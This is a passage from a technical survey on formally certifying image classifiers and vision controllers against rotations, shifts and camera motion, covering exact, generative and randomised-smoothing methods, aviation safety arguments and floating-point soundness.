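For the smaller radius, the best combined network in the table is 16 points more accurate than the one trained on interval bounds and has a higher certified rate. Its accuracy is less than 5 points below the teacher's. For the larger radius, it is still 21 points less accurate than the teacher, and the certified rate has barely changed. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast the outputs can change, reaches a certified rate of 40 percent at that radius, with an accuracy of 55 percent.

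Some of the apparent progress comes from how researchers tune their methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave old and new methods the same tuning effort and compared them at many trade-offs between accuracy and certified rate. The older methods did much better than in their published results. At 8/255, training on interval bounds was still among the best choices for users who put accuracy first.

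Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were always worse, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks do on new images.

The newer networks also need a stronger verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 6.6 percent of images for the network with 83.5 percent accuracy. A wider network reached 85.4 percent accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images and the certified rate fell to 60.3 percent. Some of the undecided images may be robust, in which case the gain in accuracy came with new false positives.

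Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to changes other than pixel noise. CGT's loss uses a randomly rotated image, whereas the combined losses use an attacked one. Replacing the random rotation with the worst one that a quick search finds would be a simple way to test whether the same idea helps with rotations.

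## Exact and probabilistic alternatives to an overapproximated input set

The certifiers for rotation described so far enclose the rotated images in a larger set, and certified training only makes a network more tolerant of the extra images. Some researchers avoid the larger set, either by describing the images with a straight line that a program can follow exactly through the network, or by testing randomly altered copies of an image and accepting a small, known chance of a wrong certificate.

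### Following a straight line exactly

A ReLU network behaves like a linear function until one of its ReLUs switches between zero and active. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present a program called ExactLine that finds every such switch along a straight line segment of inputs. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. An affine step turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the program only computes the new endpoints.
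2. Each ReLU's input changes linearly along the segment. If it starts at Q and ends at R with the opposite sign, it passes through zero at the fraction −Q/(R − Q) of the way along. The program cuts the segment there.
3. No ReLU switches within a piece, so the program applies the ReLUs to the endpoints of each piece and continues with the next layer.

The network is then linear on each piece, and so is the difference between any two class scores. The smallest margin therefore occurs at a cut or an endpoint of the segment, so there are only finitely many points to check.

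The toy network m = 0.1 + ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z) shows the difference from the earlier methods. As z goes from −1 to 1, the input of the first ReLU passes through zero at z = −0.5 and the input of the second at z = 0. The margins at −1, −0.5, 0 and 1 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the smallest margin is exactly 0.1, whereas all four relaxations failed on this range.

Exact methods usually take exponential time because a layer of d ReLUs allows 2ᵈ combinations of zero and active neurons, and an input region with many dimensions can contain a large share of them. A straight segment contains far fewer, because the input to each ReLU in the first layer crosses zero at most once along it. A first layer of 20 neurons therefore cuts the segment into at most 21 pieces, although 20 neurons allow more than a million combinations. The next layer can cut each piece again, so the maximum number of pieces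 after l layers is on the order of dˡ. This maximum grows exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width when the depth is fixed.

Most ReLUs don't switch along a typical segment. For three CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from a black image to a test image averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. On networks for ImageNet it took over an hour, mainly because of very large max-pooling layers. The program uses rounded numbers, which can slightly shift the boundaries between pieces.

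The researchers applied ExactLine to a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. They varied the distance to another aircraft approaching head-on and found a range of distances where the network advised a strong left turn, with a weak left turn advised on either side. A plot made from sampled distances had not shown this range.

To use ExactLine on an image transformation, the transformation has to be expressed as a straight line of inputs. A brightness change already is one, and a hue change becomes one if Semantify-NN's added ReLU layers come first, so ExactLine could in principle settle both cases without false positives. Rotation doesn't follow a straight line in either way, because the straight segment between a digit and its rotated copy contains blends of the two pictures instead of the rotations in between.

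### A line inside a generative model

A generative model can bend the line into the right shape. Its generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. When the latent vector moves steadily in one direction, the picture often changes in one recognisable way, such as a head turning. If G is the generator, z the latent vector of an image and v such a direction, the images to certify are

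G(z + t·v) for t from 0 to some limit

The latent vectors form a straight segment even though the images do not. If the generator and the classifier are both piecewise linear, a program can treat them as a single network and trace the segment exactly through both.

Yuan and colleagues do this in a system called GCERT. An arbitrary direction may change several features at once, or change them in jumps, so they train the generator for independence and continuity. Independence means that moving in one direction changes only one feature. Continuity means that a gradual move produces a gradual change, so a segment that ends at a certain degree of rotation should pass through all the smaller ones.

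With these segments, complete certification of an MNIST network took less than 4 seconds per image. Yuan and colleagues also compared the range of values that their method and DeepG allow for the pixels:

| Transformation | DeepG | GCERT | Reduction from DeepG | Excess of DeepG over GCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.120 | 0.075 | 38 percent | 60 percent |
| Shift | 0.144 | 0.087 | 40 percent | 66 percent |

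The GCERT paper describes this result as "60% tighter" in its introduction and as an improvement of "around 40%" in its evaluation. Both figures come from the same measurements. DeepG's range for rotation is 60 percent wider than GCERT's, so GCERT's is about 40 percent narrower than DeepG's. A reduction is usually stated the second way.

### What the completeness claim covers

The proof is exact for the images that the generator produces. GCERT can either prove that the network classifies all of them correctly or find a misclassified one. But neither soundness nor completeness automatically extends to true rotations of the original image.

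A piecewise linear generator cannot reproduce a rotation exactly. It turns a straight latent segment into a chain of straight segments, whereas the pixel curve of a rotated image bends. For the earlier curve t(1 − t), a chain of ten equal pieces with its corners on the curve lies up to 0.0025 below it. Using more pieces shrinks the gap but doesn't close it, and training doesn't guarantee that the corners lie on the curve. A network could classify every image on the chain correctly and still fail on a true rotation just beside it. It could also fail only on a slightly distorted image that no rotation produces, which would again be a spurious counterexample.

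One repair would be to measure how far the true rotations can lie from the chain and certify all images within that distance. This would restore soundness for rotation, but the certified set would again include images that no rotation produces.

The evidence for continuity is also weaker than the completeness argument needs. Yuan and colleagues encourage continuity with a term in the training loss, which training lowers but does not force to zero. They also checked 10,000 samples, measuring each object's transformation from the rectangle that encloses it. Even if all 10,000 random samples passed, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 fail. That is good evidence about the generator, but it is not enough for a proof about every point on a segment.

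The comparison with DeepG has a related weakness. DeepG's bounds must contain each pixel's value at every true rotation, while GCERT's range must contain only the generated values. A generator that turned the digit too little would produce narrower ranges, and one that ignored the angle would produce ranges of width zero. The figures of 0.075 and 0.120 therefore describe different sets of images and do not show that GCERT encloses the true rotations more tightly. A direct comparison would also need the distance between the generated images and the true ones.

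DeepG's description is the better standard for rotation because an exact formula exists. Yuan and colleagues' case for a generative model is much stronger for changes of weather, artistic style or facial expression. There is no formula for which pixels change when fog thickens or a person starts to smile, so DeepG has nothing to bound. Such changes can only be certified with a generative model as the specification, which is why Yuan and colleagues used one in the driving test with rain and fog.

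Such a certificate is still useful if people can inspect the generated pictures and agree that they look like fog. However, it covers only pictures the model can generate. If the model never produces fog with headlights shining through it, the certificate doesn't apply to that situation.

### Certifying a share of the images

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (*Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, 2020) had already certified line segments in the latent space of a generative model, using a program called ApproxLine. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent vectors, and the generator turns the points between them into images of intermediate head positions. A second network detects attributes such as "bald" or "young", which should not change as the head turns. If the user trusts the generator, the certificate can test the detector, and vice versa. If the user trusts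 neither, it shows whether the two agree.

Convex bounds fail badly on such images because they must also cover the average of the path's two ends, which shows two half-transparent faces looking in opposite directions. In a test on 100 pairs of MNIST images, two zonotope verifiers proved nothing. Exact propagation avoids this problem but can run out of memory, because a generator cuts the line into many more pieces than a typical classifier does.

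ApproxLine combines the two approaches. It keeps long pieces as exact segments and groups short, neighbouring pieces into boxes, which it propagates with interval arithmetic. Each box covers only a small part of the path, so the set can still follow the path's bends and does not have to contain the average of the two faces.

The program also records what share of the original segment each piece or box represents. In a small example by the same researchers, a chain of four pieces has shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU layer cuts the first and third in half, which makes six pieces. ApproxLine puts the first five in one box with a share of 0.6 and keeps the last as a segment. After the final layer, the whole box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and part of the segment lies on the wrong side, so the classifier is correct on at least 60 percent of the path. Because the segment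 is exact, the program can compute how much of it is classified correctly and raise this bound.

Quantitative certification computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on how often the property holds, instead of deciding whether it always holds. A box that lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary counts towards both bounds, and a box that crosses the boundary counts only towards the upper one. Overapproximation therefore produces a gap between the bounds instead of a false alarm for the whole path.

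The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be tiny. When Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to one face, ApproxLine proved that 30 of 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole path. The attribute "no beard" changed, and ApproxLine's bounds on the share of the path where it stayed the same were 0.83522 and 0.83528. For 100 pairs of photographs, the average gap was below 0.002, and the computation took less than 30 seconds, although the generator and the detector together had almost 100,000 neurons.

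Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) published the method as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*. GCERT's training for independence and continuity is meant to make the images along such a path more reliable. Yuan and colleagues also report quantitative bounds for changes to faces.

The share is measured by distance in the latent space, where equal steps need not correspond to equal turns of the head. A bound of 83.5 percent is therefore not the probability that the detector will be right about a real photograph, and it does not help against an attacker, who can choose the worst point on the path.

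*PROVEN* (2018) uses probability differently, by assuming that pixel noise is random instead of chosen by an attacker. It certifies larger noise than worst-case methods but allows a 0.01 percent chance that the noise changes the answer. Mirman and colleagues argue that it could prove nothing about their generated images because it starts from linear bounds such as CROWN's.

### Certifying a vote

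Randomised smoothing turns a network into a new classifier without analysing the network's layers. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier rotates it by many random angles, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common class.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for such a vote. Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winning class has a share of at least p of the votes, and every other class has at most q. If two rotations in a row equal a single rotation by the sum of their angles, the winner stays the same for every rotation of the image up to

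(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 30 degrees, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the guarantee covers 38 degrees in either direction.

This is because rotating the image only shifts the bell curve of random angles. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new curves overlap heavily, so only a limited share of the votes can change, no matter how erratically the network's predictions vary between angles.

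A program cannot compute the vote shares exactly, because there are infinitely many angles, so it draws a random sample and applies a standard statistical bound. If 100 random copies all receive the same class, the true share is at least 0.955 with 99 percent confidence, and the certified range for σ = 30 degrees is 51 degrees. If 1,000 copies all receive the same class, the share is at least 0.995 and the range is 78 degrees. The remaining 1 percent is the chance that the sample made the share look higher than it is. A correct certificate covers every angle in the range, so the 1 percent does not mean that the classifier may fail at 1 percent of the angles.

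Smoothing scales to large networks because it only requires forward passes. It computes no bounds for individual neurons, so depth and unusual activations do not introduce looseness.

### Dealing with interpolation

Real rotations don't satisfy the condition in the theorem. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels again.

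Fischer and colleagues handle this difference with a second vote inside the first. For each randomly rotated copy, they add random noise to the pixels many times and take the most common class. This inner vote is robust to any pixel change up to a certain Euclidean size. If the interpolation error is smaller than that, it cannot affect the result, and the guarantee for rotation holds again. They bound the error with interval arithmetic, dividing the angle range into pieces as the earlier certifiers do. The looseness of the intervals matters less here because they only have to bound a small difference between two images.

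The method can also certify an image that arrives already rotated. DeepG starts from the original image, so its results on test images indicate how often a network will be robust, but a camera in use never supplies the original. Rotating the received image back does not quite restore the original, so proving that the network is stable around the received image is not enough. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute intervals that contain every original that could have produced the received image, and bound the interpolation error for all of them. They proved that the original would have received the same class for 81 percent of MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees. For larger images, the intervals for the possible originals make the error bound much looser.

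Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, separate the transformations that add up exactly from those that do not. Two Gaussian blurs in a row, for example, equal one stronger blur, so a vote over random blurs is enough. For rotation, they use only the vote over pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image by many angles in the range.
2. For each rotated image, use the vote to certify a ball of surrounding images.
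3. Compute an upper bound on how far any rotation in the range can lie from the nearest sampled one.
4. If this distance is smaller than the radius of the balls, the balls cover the whole curve and the proof is complete.

Suppose the image moves by at most 0.3 in Euclidean distance per degree of rotation. If the vote certifies a ball of radius greater than 0.15 around each sample, samples one degree apart are enough. A single noise ball around all the rotations was unworkable for an MNIST digit, but many small balls can cover the curve of rotated images closely.

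With this method, the TSS researchers certified 30.4 percent of ImageNet test images for rotations up to 30 degrees. Fischer and colleagues report 16 percent for the same range, but for ImageNet they estimated the largest interpolation error from only ten random rotations. They acknowledge that this formally limits the guarantee to random attacks. The TSS bound on the distance between samples covers every angle, so only the vote adds a chance of error.

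### False positives in a vote

Smoothing can still fail to certify a robust classifier. The certificate must hold for the worst-case network with the observed vote shares, and the actual network may be much more robust than that. Too few samples or a loose bound on the interpolation error can also prevent certification. When the sample is too small to determine which class wins the vote, the classifier abstains.

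The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote. The original network's prediction may still change at some angle in the certified range, so anyone relying on the certificate has to run the smoothed classifier in operation, which can take a great deal of computation. For MNIST, Fischer and colleagues used 200 random rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each, or two million network runs per image. Their smaller setting for ImageNet required 125,000 runs and about 100 seconds.

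Accuracy also falls, because the network has to recognise noisy pictures. The ImageNet network that Fischer and colleagues trained for this purpose classified 38 percent of images correctly, compared with 76 percent for a standard one. For 30-degree rotations, with the same allowance for interpolation error, the certified rate was 6 percent on the full dataset and 50 percent on Restricted ImageNet, which has similar photographs but only ten classes. They conclude that the robustness of the underlying network limits their method more than image size does.

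Fischer and colleagues also tested a simpler version that ignores the interpolation error and leaves out the inner vote over pixel noise. It is fast and works well as a practical defence, but it gives no certificate. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30 degrees, an attack with 100 random angles cut the accuracy of an ordinary network to 26 percent, while the simpler version kept it at 85 percent.

### The case for deterministic proofs

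Supporters of deterministic methods object first that a probabilistic certificate can be wrong. Yang et al. and Yuan et al. both consider such a guarantee too weak for safety-critical uses. At 99 percent confidence per image, a program that certifies 10,000 images could issue about 100 wrong certificates on average, and nobody would know which ones were wrong.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because the chance of error is easy to reduce. When all the copies agree, reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only three times as many samples for the same certified range. A deterministic proof can also be wrong, because of rounding errors or mistakes in the code, such as the missing slope that Durand and colleagues found. Software errors affect smoothing too, and Fischer and colleagues had to correct their published results after the TSS researchers pointed out a bug.

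The results on small images are a better argument. The table gives the percentage of all test images certified and the time per image. The comparison is rough because the networks and computers differ.

| Dataset and rotation | Super-DeepG | Smoothing by Fischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° | 98 percent, 0.4 seconds | 90 percent, 74 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | 65 percent, 7.6 seconds | 37 percent, 144 seconds |

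Super-DeepG also certifies the network itself, which needs only one run per image once deployed. The advantage reverses for larger images. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified only 18 percent of images, even for rotations of 5 degrees.

ImageNet pictures can be checked deterministically if the rotation program copies the nearest pixel instead of blending four (bilinear interpolation). A range of angles then produces only finitely many different images, and a program can test each one. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for rotations of up to 2 degrees, taking 714 seconds per image. With bilinear interpolation, the image varies continuously with the angle, so a program cannot test every possible image individually.

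## Using these certificates in safety-critical vision systems

Before a vision network can help land an aircraft or drive a car, its developers have to present a safety argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Geometric certificates can supply evidence about small changes of viewpoint, and their false-positive rate largely determines how much.

### What certificates and failures contribute

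A certificate rules out every error that one transformation, within a given range, could cause on one image, including errors that testing would miss. It does not cover other images, so certified rates on test images support only a statistical claim about new ones. For example, if a certifier proves a network robust on all of 100 randomly chosen images, we can be 95 percent confident only that the network is robust on at least 97 percent of similar images.

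When a failure is confirmed, engineers can reproduce it, retrain the network, or restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. An undecided case doesn't show whether the system is safe, so someone still has to investigate it or find other evidence that covers it.

If most cases stay undecided, users tend to shrink the problem until the certifier succeeds. They can certify a smaller range of movement, but a certificate for 1 degree is not enough for a camera that can turn by 5 degrees. They can use a smaller network with smaller images, but smaller images lose detail. Or they can choose a less critical function, whose safety argument needs less proof, but then the most critical functions, which would benefit most from a proof, go without one.

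### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues made all of these reductions in a single study. Their network detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. They chose this function for its low criticality, and they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels because formal verification does not yet scale to larger ones. They certified the network against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and rotations of 1 degree.

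The images came from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches. An image counted as positive if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and negative if it covered less than one. The researchers left out everything in between, which removed the hardest cases. The classifier got 594 of 656 test images right. It missed 26 of 187 runways and reported a runway in 36 of the 469 images without one.

The researchers drew a sample of the correctly classified images for verification. They certified 16 percent of the sample for the 10-centimetre shifts and 1 percent for the 1-degree rotations. They describe the classifier's robustness as limited and conclude that even simple networks struggle with camera motion.

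The size of these movements in the image makes that conclusion doubtful. For a level camera at height z above flat ground, a sideways movement Δy shifts a point that lies r rows below the image centre by

r · Δy / z

pixels. At a height of 30 metres, a movement of 10 centimetres shifts the bottom row of a 32-pixel image by 16 · 0.1 / 30, or about 0.05 pixels, and everything above it by less. Rolling the camera by 1 degree moves the corners of the image by about 0.4 pixels. The researchers had also trained the network on images that they had randomly rotated by up to 10 degrees, shifted and distorted in perspective. It would be surprising if such tiny movements really changed the answer on 84 to 99 percent of the images that the network classifies correctly.

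The input enclosure may explain part of the result. In their benchmark tests, Durand and colleagues shifted the linear bounds with a tolerance of 0.01, so a bound can lie 0.01 from the pixel curve even at its closest point. A shift of 0.05 pixels changes a pixel by less than 0.01 wherever neighbouring pixels differ by less than about 0.2. If the runway test used the same tolerance, the enclosure added more variation to much of the image than the camera movement did. The enclosure also let each pixel vary independently, and the network had not been trained against such noise.

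The researchers report neither timeouts nor a search for real failures in this test. Running the classifier at every thousandth of a degree would show how many of the failures are real, and would take about 1,000 network runs per image. Repeating the proof with a tolerance of 0.001 would show how many of the failures come from the enclosure.

### How much of the benchmark weakness is real

Durand and colleagues also tested networks from the verification competition, using the exact verifier VENUS on 100 images per dataset. They found "systematic weaknesses" to changes of perspective. The table gives the number of images for sideways turns of up to 5 degrees.

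| Network | Certified | Timed out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| MNIST, six layers | 7 | 3 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 7 | 1 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6 | 50 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1 | 4 | 95 |

Half of the images for the wide CIFAR-10 network are undecided because time ran out, so its 6 percent is weak evidence of how robust it is. The last column combines images that the network may have misclassified from the start with counterexamples that VENUS found in the enclosure. These counterexamples may be spurious, as with the results of Batten and colleagues, and the researchers report no check that a real camera movement produces them, so none of the column's figures is a count of confirmed failures.

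For the two-layer MNIST network, the certified rate fell from 76 percent at 1 degree to 68, 57, 41 and 25 percent at 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees, and to zero at 10. To explain this decline, Durand and colleagues point to the pixel curves, which are harder to enclose over a wide range, and name input splitting as the usual remedy. Their explanation implies false positives rather than a weak network. Dividing the 10 degrees into ten pieces would test this, and would take eight or nine minutes per image at the benchmark's average of about 50 seconds per run.

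Comparisons between camera motions also depend on the focal length. Images of handwritten digits have no camera focal length, so the researchers chose one that gave reasonable-looking movements. With a focal length of 28 pixels, for example, a 5-degree sideways turn would shift the whole digit by about 2.4 pixels, while a 5-degree roll would move the corners by 1.7 pixels and leave the centre in place. The certified rate could then be lower for turning simply because the image moves further.

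The results are most extreme on the German traffic-sign benchmark GTSRB, where the researchers certified no image for any of six camera motions. They report 178 timeouts in these 600 cases, so timeouts alone left about 30 percent undecided. Their more detailed results show no timeouts for this network, but its average verification time of 5,324 seconds, compared with 41 for CIFAR-10, suggests that the figure of 178 is right.

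A real weakness is more plausible here than for the runway classifier, because Durand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these traffic-sign networks fail even under pixel noise. They also ruled out black borders as the cause, since filling the uncovered edges with mirrored image content instead of black left the results unchanged. However, the share of real failures among the other 422 cases will remain unknown until someone checks the counterexamples.

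### Runway detection at Airbus and ONERA

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed Super-DeepG to verify networks that detect the runway during landing. They found no existing tool that was precise, fast and able to handle large networks. They need deterministic, sound guarantees, so they also rejected randomised smoothing and unsound search methods.

Super-DeepG uses the open-source verification library auto_LiRPA to add the image transformation to a network as an extra first layer. An engineer can then verify the combined network with the library's standard methods. The published tests use digits, small photographs and TinyImageNet, not runway images. They cover rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting, but not the perspective changes of an approaching aircraft.

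The tool also handles only classification so far, and Cohen and colleagues name object detection as the next step. A classifier should give the same answer when the image rotates, whereas a detector's answer should rotate with the image. If c(θ) is the true position of a runway corner after a rotation by θ, and p(θ) is the predicted position, the property becomes

distance between p(θ) and c(θ) ≤ tolerance, for every allowed θ

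When a detector predicts the position of a corner, the true position also moves as the image rotates, which creates a new source of false positives. For example, rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction move a corner 100 pixels from the centre of the image by about 17 pixels over the whole range. With separate intervals for the predicted and true positions, a certifier would compare the prediction at −5 degrees with the truth at +5 and compute an error of 17 pixels even for a perfect detector. Linear bounds in the rotation angle θ can avoid most of this error, because the certifier can subtract the true position before it looks for the worst angle. Many detectors also produce overlapping candidate boxes and discard the duplicates, and a certifier would have to bound that selection too.

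### Controllers that act on images

In a vehicle that steers by camera, each action changes the next image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends DeepG to such feedback loops. The method computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, such as every angle a pendulum can take. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe.

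Different parts of a scene can move differently, so the researchers treat each object separately. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. The image of the first arm rotates with its joint angle. The image of the second arm rotates with its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first. Each object has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at blurred edges. For one object on a fixed background, the combined pixel is

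α · object + (1 − α) · background

For each time step, the program does the following:

1. Translate the range of possible states into a range of rotations and shifts for each object.
2. Use DeepG to bound the pixels and the mask of each object.
3. Combine the objects into linear bounds on the whole image.
4. Carry these bounds through the controller to obtain a range of actions.
5. Compute the range of next states from the current states and the actions, and start again.

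The tests used controllers with six fully connected layers on three standard simulations: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot. Bounding one colour image of 100 by 100 pixels took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. Combining the objects loosened the bounds only slightly.

The state bounds still became looser with every time step, because a wider range of states produces a wider range of images, which widens the range of actions. Estornell and colleagues measured the looseness as the distance from each bound to the nearest sampled state. This measure can overstate the looseness, since random samples may miss the most extreme states. The bounds grew loosest for Acrobot with the largest images. Image size may not be the cause, because each size required a separately trained controller, and some controllers may behave less predictably than others.

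A false positive here means the computed set includes an unsafe state that the system never reaches. The researchers warn that a user who trusts such a result could restrict the system unnecessarily. Their method needs exact equations for the system's motion and a scene that divides into known objects. These are available in a simulator, but using the certificate on a real vehicle would require separate evidence that the simulated images and motions match the real ones.

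### What aviation regulators ask for

Durand and colleagues write that regulated industries require formal guarantees of robustness for vision networks. The official European guidance is less specific. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them and, where practicable, suggests ways to meet those objectives. It addresses challenges including ensuring robustness and the absence of "unintended behaviour", and its example applications include a visual landing guidance system. EASA notes that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

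Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments until August. The draft adds advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent.

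In a summary for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) expects developers to show that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions in which they intend it to be used. The evidence includes robustness testing, verification, and monitoring in service, with more effort where the risk is higher. The summary does not mention formal proofs, so a certificate is one possible way to support a claim of robustness but not a stated requirement.

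The operational domain determines the range of transformations that a safety argument based on geometric certificates has to cover. If a camera mount can vibrate by 2 degrees, the argument has to cover 2 degrees, even if the certifier succeeds only up to half a degree. Developers then have to address the rest with tests, a better mount or a backup system. Proportionality also explains why developers start with less critical functions. Durand and colleagues chose a low-criticality classifier, citing recommendations in the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and the European concept paper.

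A regulator may also ask why it should trust the certifier. EASA says that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Certifiers are conventional software, but the same reasoning would apply to them. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their published formula for camera roll, which had omitted the position of the image centre. Later that month, they added a missing term to the interpolation code.

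### When the deployed network differs from the proof

Even a certifier without such mistakes can issue a certificate that fails in use, because most proofs ignore the rounding in the deployed network. In single precision, the standard 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

therefore gives 0 in single precision and 1 in the more precise 64-bit format. The order matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors and software libraries often change the order of additions to save time.

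Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a hidden switch into an MNIST network. They added neurons that compute sums whose floating-point result depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and that result decides whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another version depended on the order of the additions. On the same type of processor and with the same library, its accuracy was 0.11 percent when it received one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it received ten.

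The researchers ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. These included DeepPoly and a branch-and-bound verifier based on β-CROWN, run in three configurations. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images, because the hidden behaviour could make every answer wrong.

| Hidden switch | Configurations that passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Number precision | 0 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 |
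| Order of additions, harder | 4 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 |

Very few orders of addition trigger the hardest switch, and none of the eight computing environments tested triggered it. The researchers still count it as a failure of the verifiers, because a user can rarely list every order that a complex system might use.

These networks were designed as attacks. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly for images whose margin is close to zero. If engineers can show that rounding changes each score by at most η, they can require the lower bound on the margin to be above 2η instead of above zero. This protects against rounding but creates new false positives, because it rejects robust images whose margins are between zero and 2η.

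Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound if it follows the deployed network's order of additions, with the same precision and rounding, but they do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks. Their condition requires a system that always computes in the same way. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is bounded, as an alternative. A certificate should apply to a fixed combination of hardware, software, number format and batch size, and a change to any of these calls for a new check.

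### Choosing a method

A user who needs certificates can first calculate how many pieces the time allows. For example, certifying 10,000 images in one day on one GPU leaves 8.6 seconds per image. At Super-DeepG's speed of about 7 milliseconds per piece on MNIST, that is enough for about 1,200 pieces. With one parameter, all of them can go to dividing its range. With two parameters, each range can be divided into about 35 pieces, and with four, into only five. In practice, the numbers for two or more parameters are even lower.

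The table suggests where to start.

| Parameters and network | First method to try | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One or two, up to TinyImageNet size | Super-DeepG with narrow pieces | Seconds per image |
| One or two, and retraining is possible | CGT training, then FGV | Up to about a second per image, but possibly lower accuracy |
| Three or four, and retraining is possible | CGT training, then FGV | Over 90 percent certified on MNIST, about 40 percent on CIFAR-10 |
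| Three or four, with a fixed network | DeepG with few pieces | Many undecided images |
| Camera motion over a flat scene | The method of Durand and colleagues, on a divided range | Under a minute per piece on MNIST, about half an hour on CIFAR-10 |
| Rotation of large photographs | Randomised smoothing | Minutes per image, and a certificate only for the vote |

The choice then proceeds as follows:

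1. Take the range from the intended use, before running any certifier.
2. Search this range for real failures. If there are many, improve the network first.
3. Run the method from the table on about 100 images.
4. If many images stay undecided, narrow the pieces until the certified rate stops rising or the time runs out.
5. If the rate stops rising too early, find out whether the enclosure or the network's layers cause the looseness. Tighten the enclosure, or use a more precise verifier such as α,β-CROWN.
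6. If neither helps, retrain the network for the certifier, or cover the remaining range with other evidence.

If nobody can retrain a network that processes photographs or replace it with a voting classifier, a search such as GeoRobust's may be the only practical option. The safety argument should present the search result as test evidence, not as a proof.

### What to report

A certified rate is hard to interpret without the settings behind it. A useful report gives:

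- The transformation and its full range. For camera motion, this includes the focal length and the position of the camera, because 1 degree can mean a small or a large movement in the image.
- The width of the pieces, and the tolerance of the linear bounds.
- The interpolation method and the padding, which fills areas outside the original picture.
- The number of images, and whether the rates are shares of all images or only of those classified correctly. Durand and colleagues sampled only correctly classified images for the runway test, but describe the benchmark sets simply as 100 test images.
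- The certified share.
- The refuted share, counting only failures that someone has reproduced with an allowed transformation, along with the parameter values.
- The undecided share, including every counterexample that exists only in the enclosure, and how thoroughly the researchers searched for real failures.
- The timed-out share, listed separately, with the time limit and the hardware.
- The number format and software of both the certifier and the deployed network.
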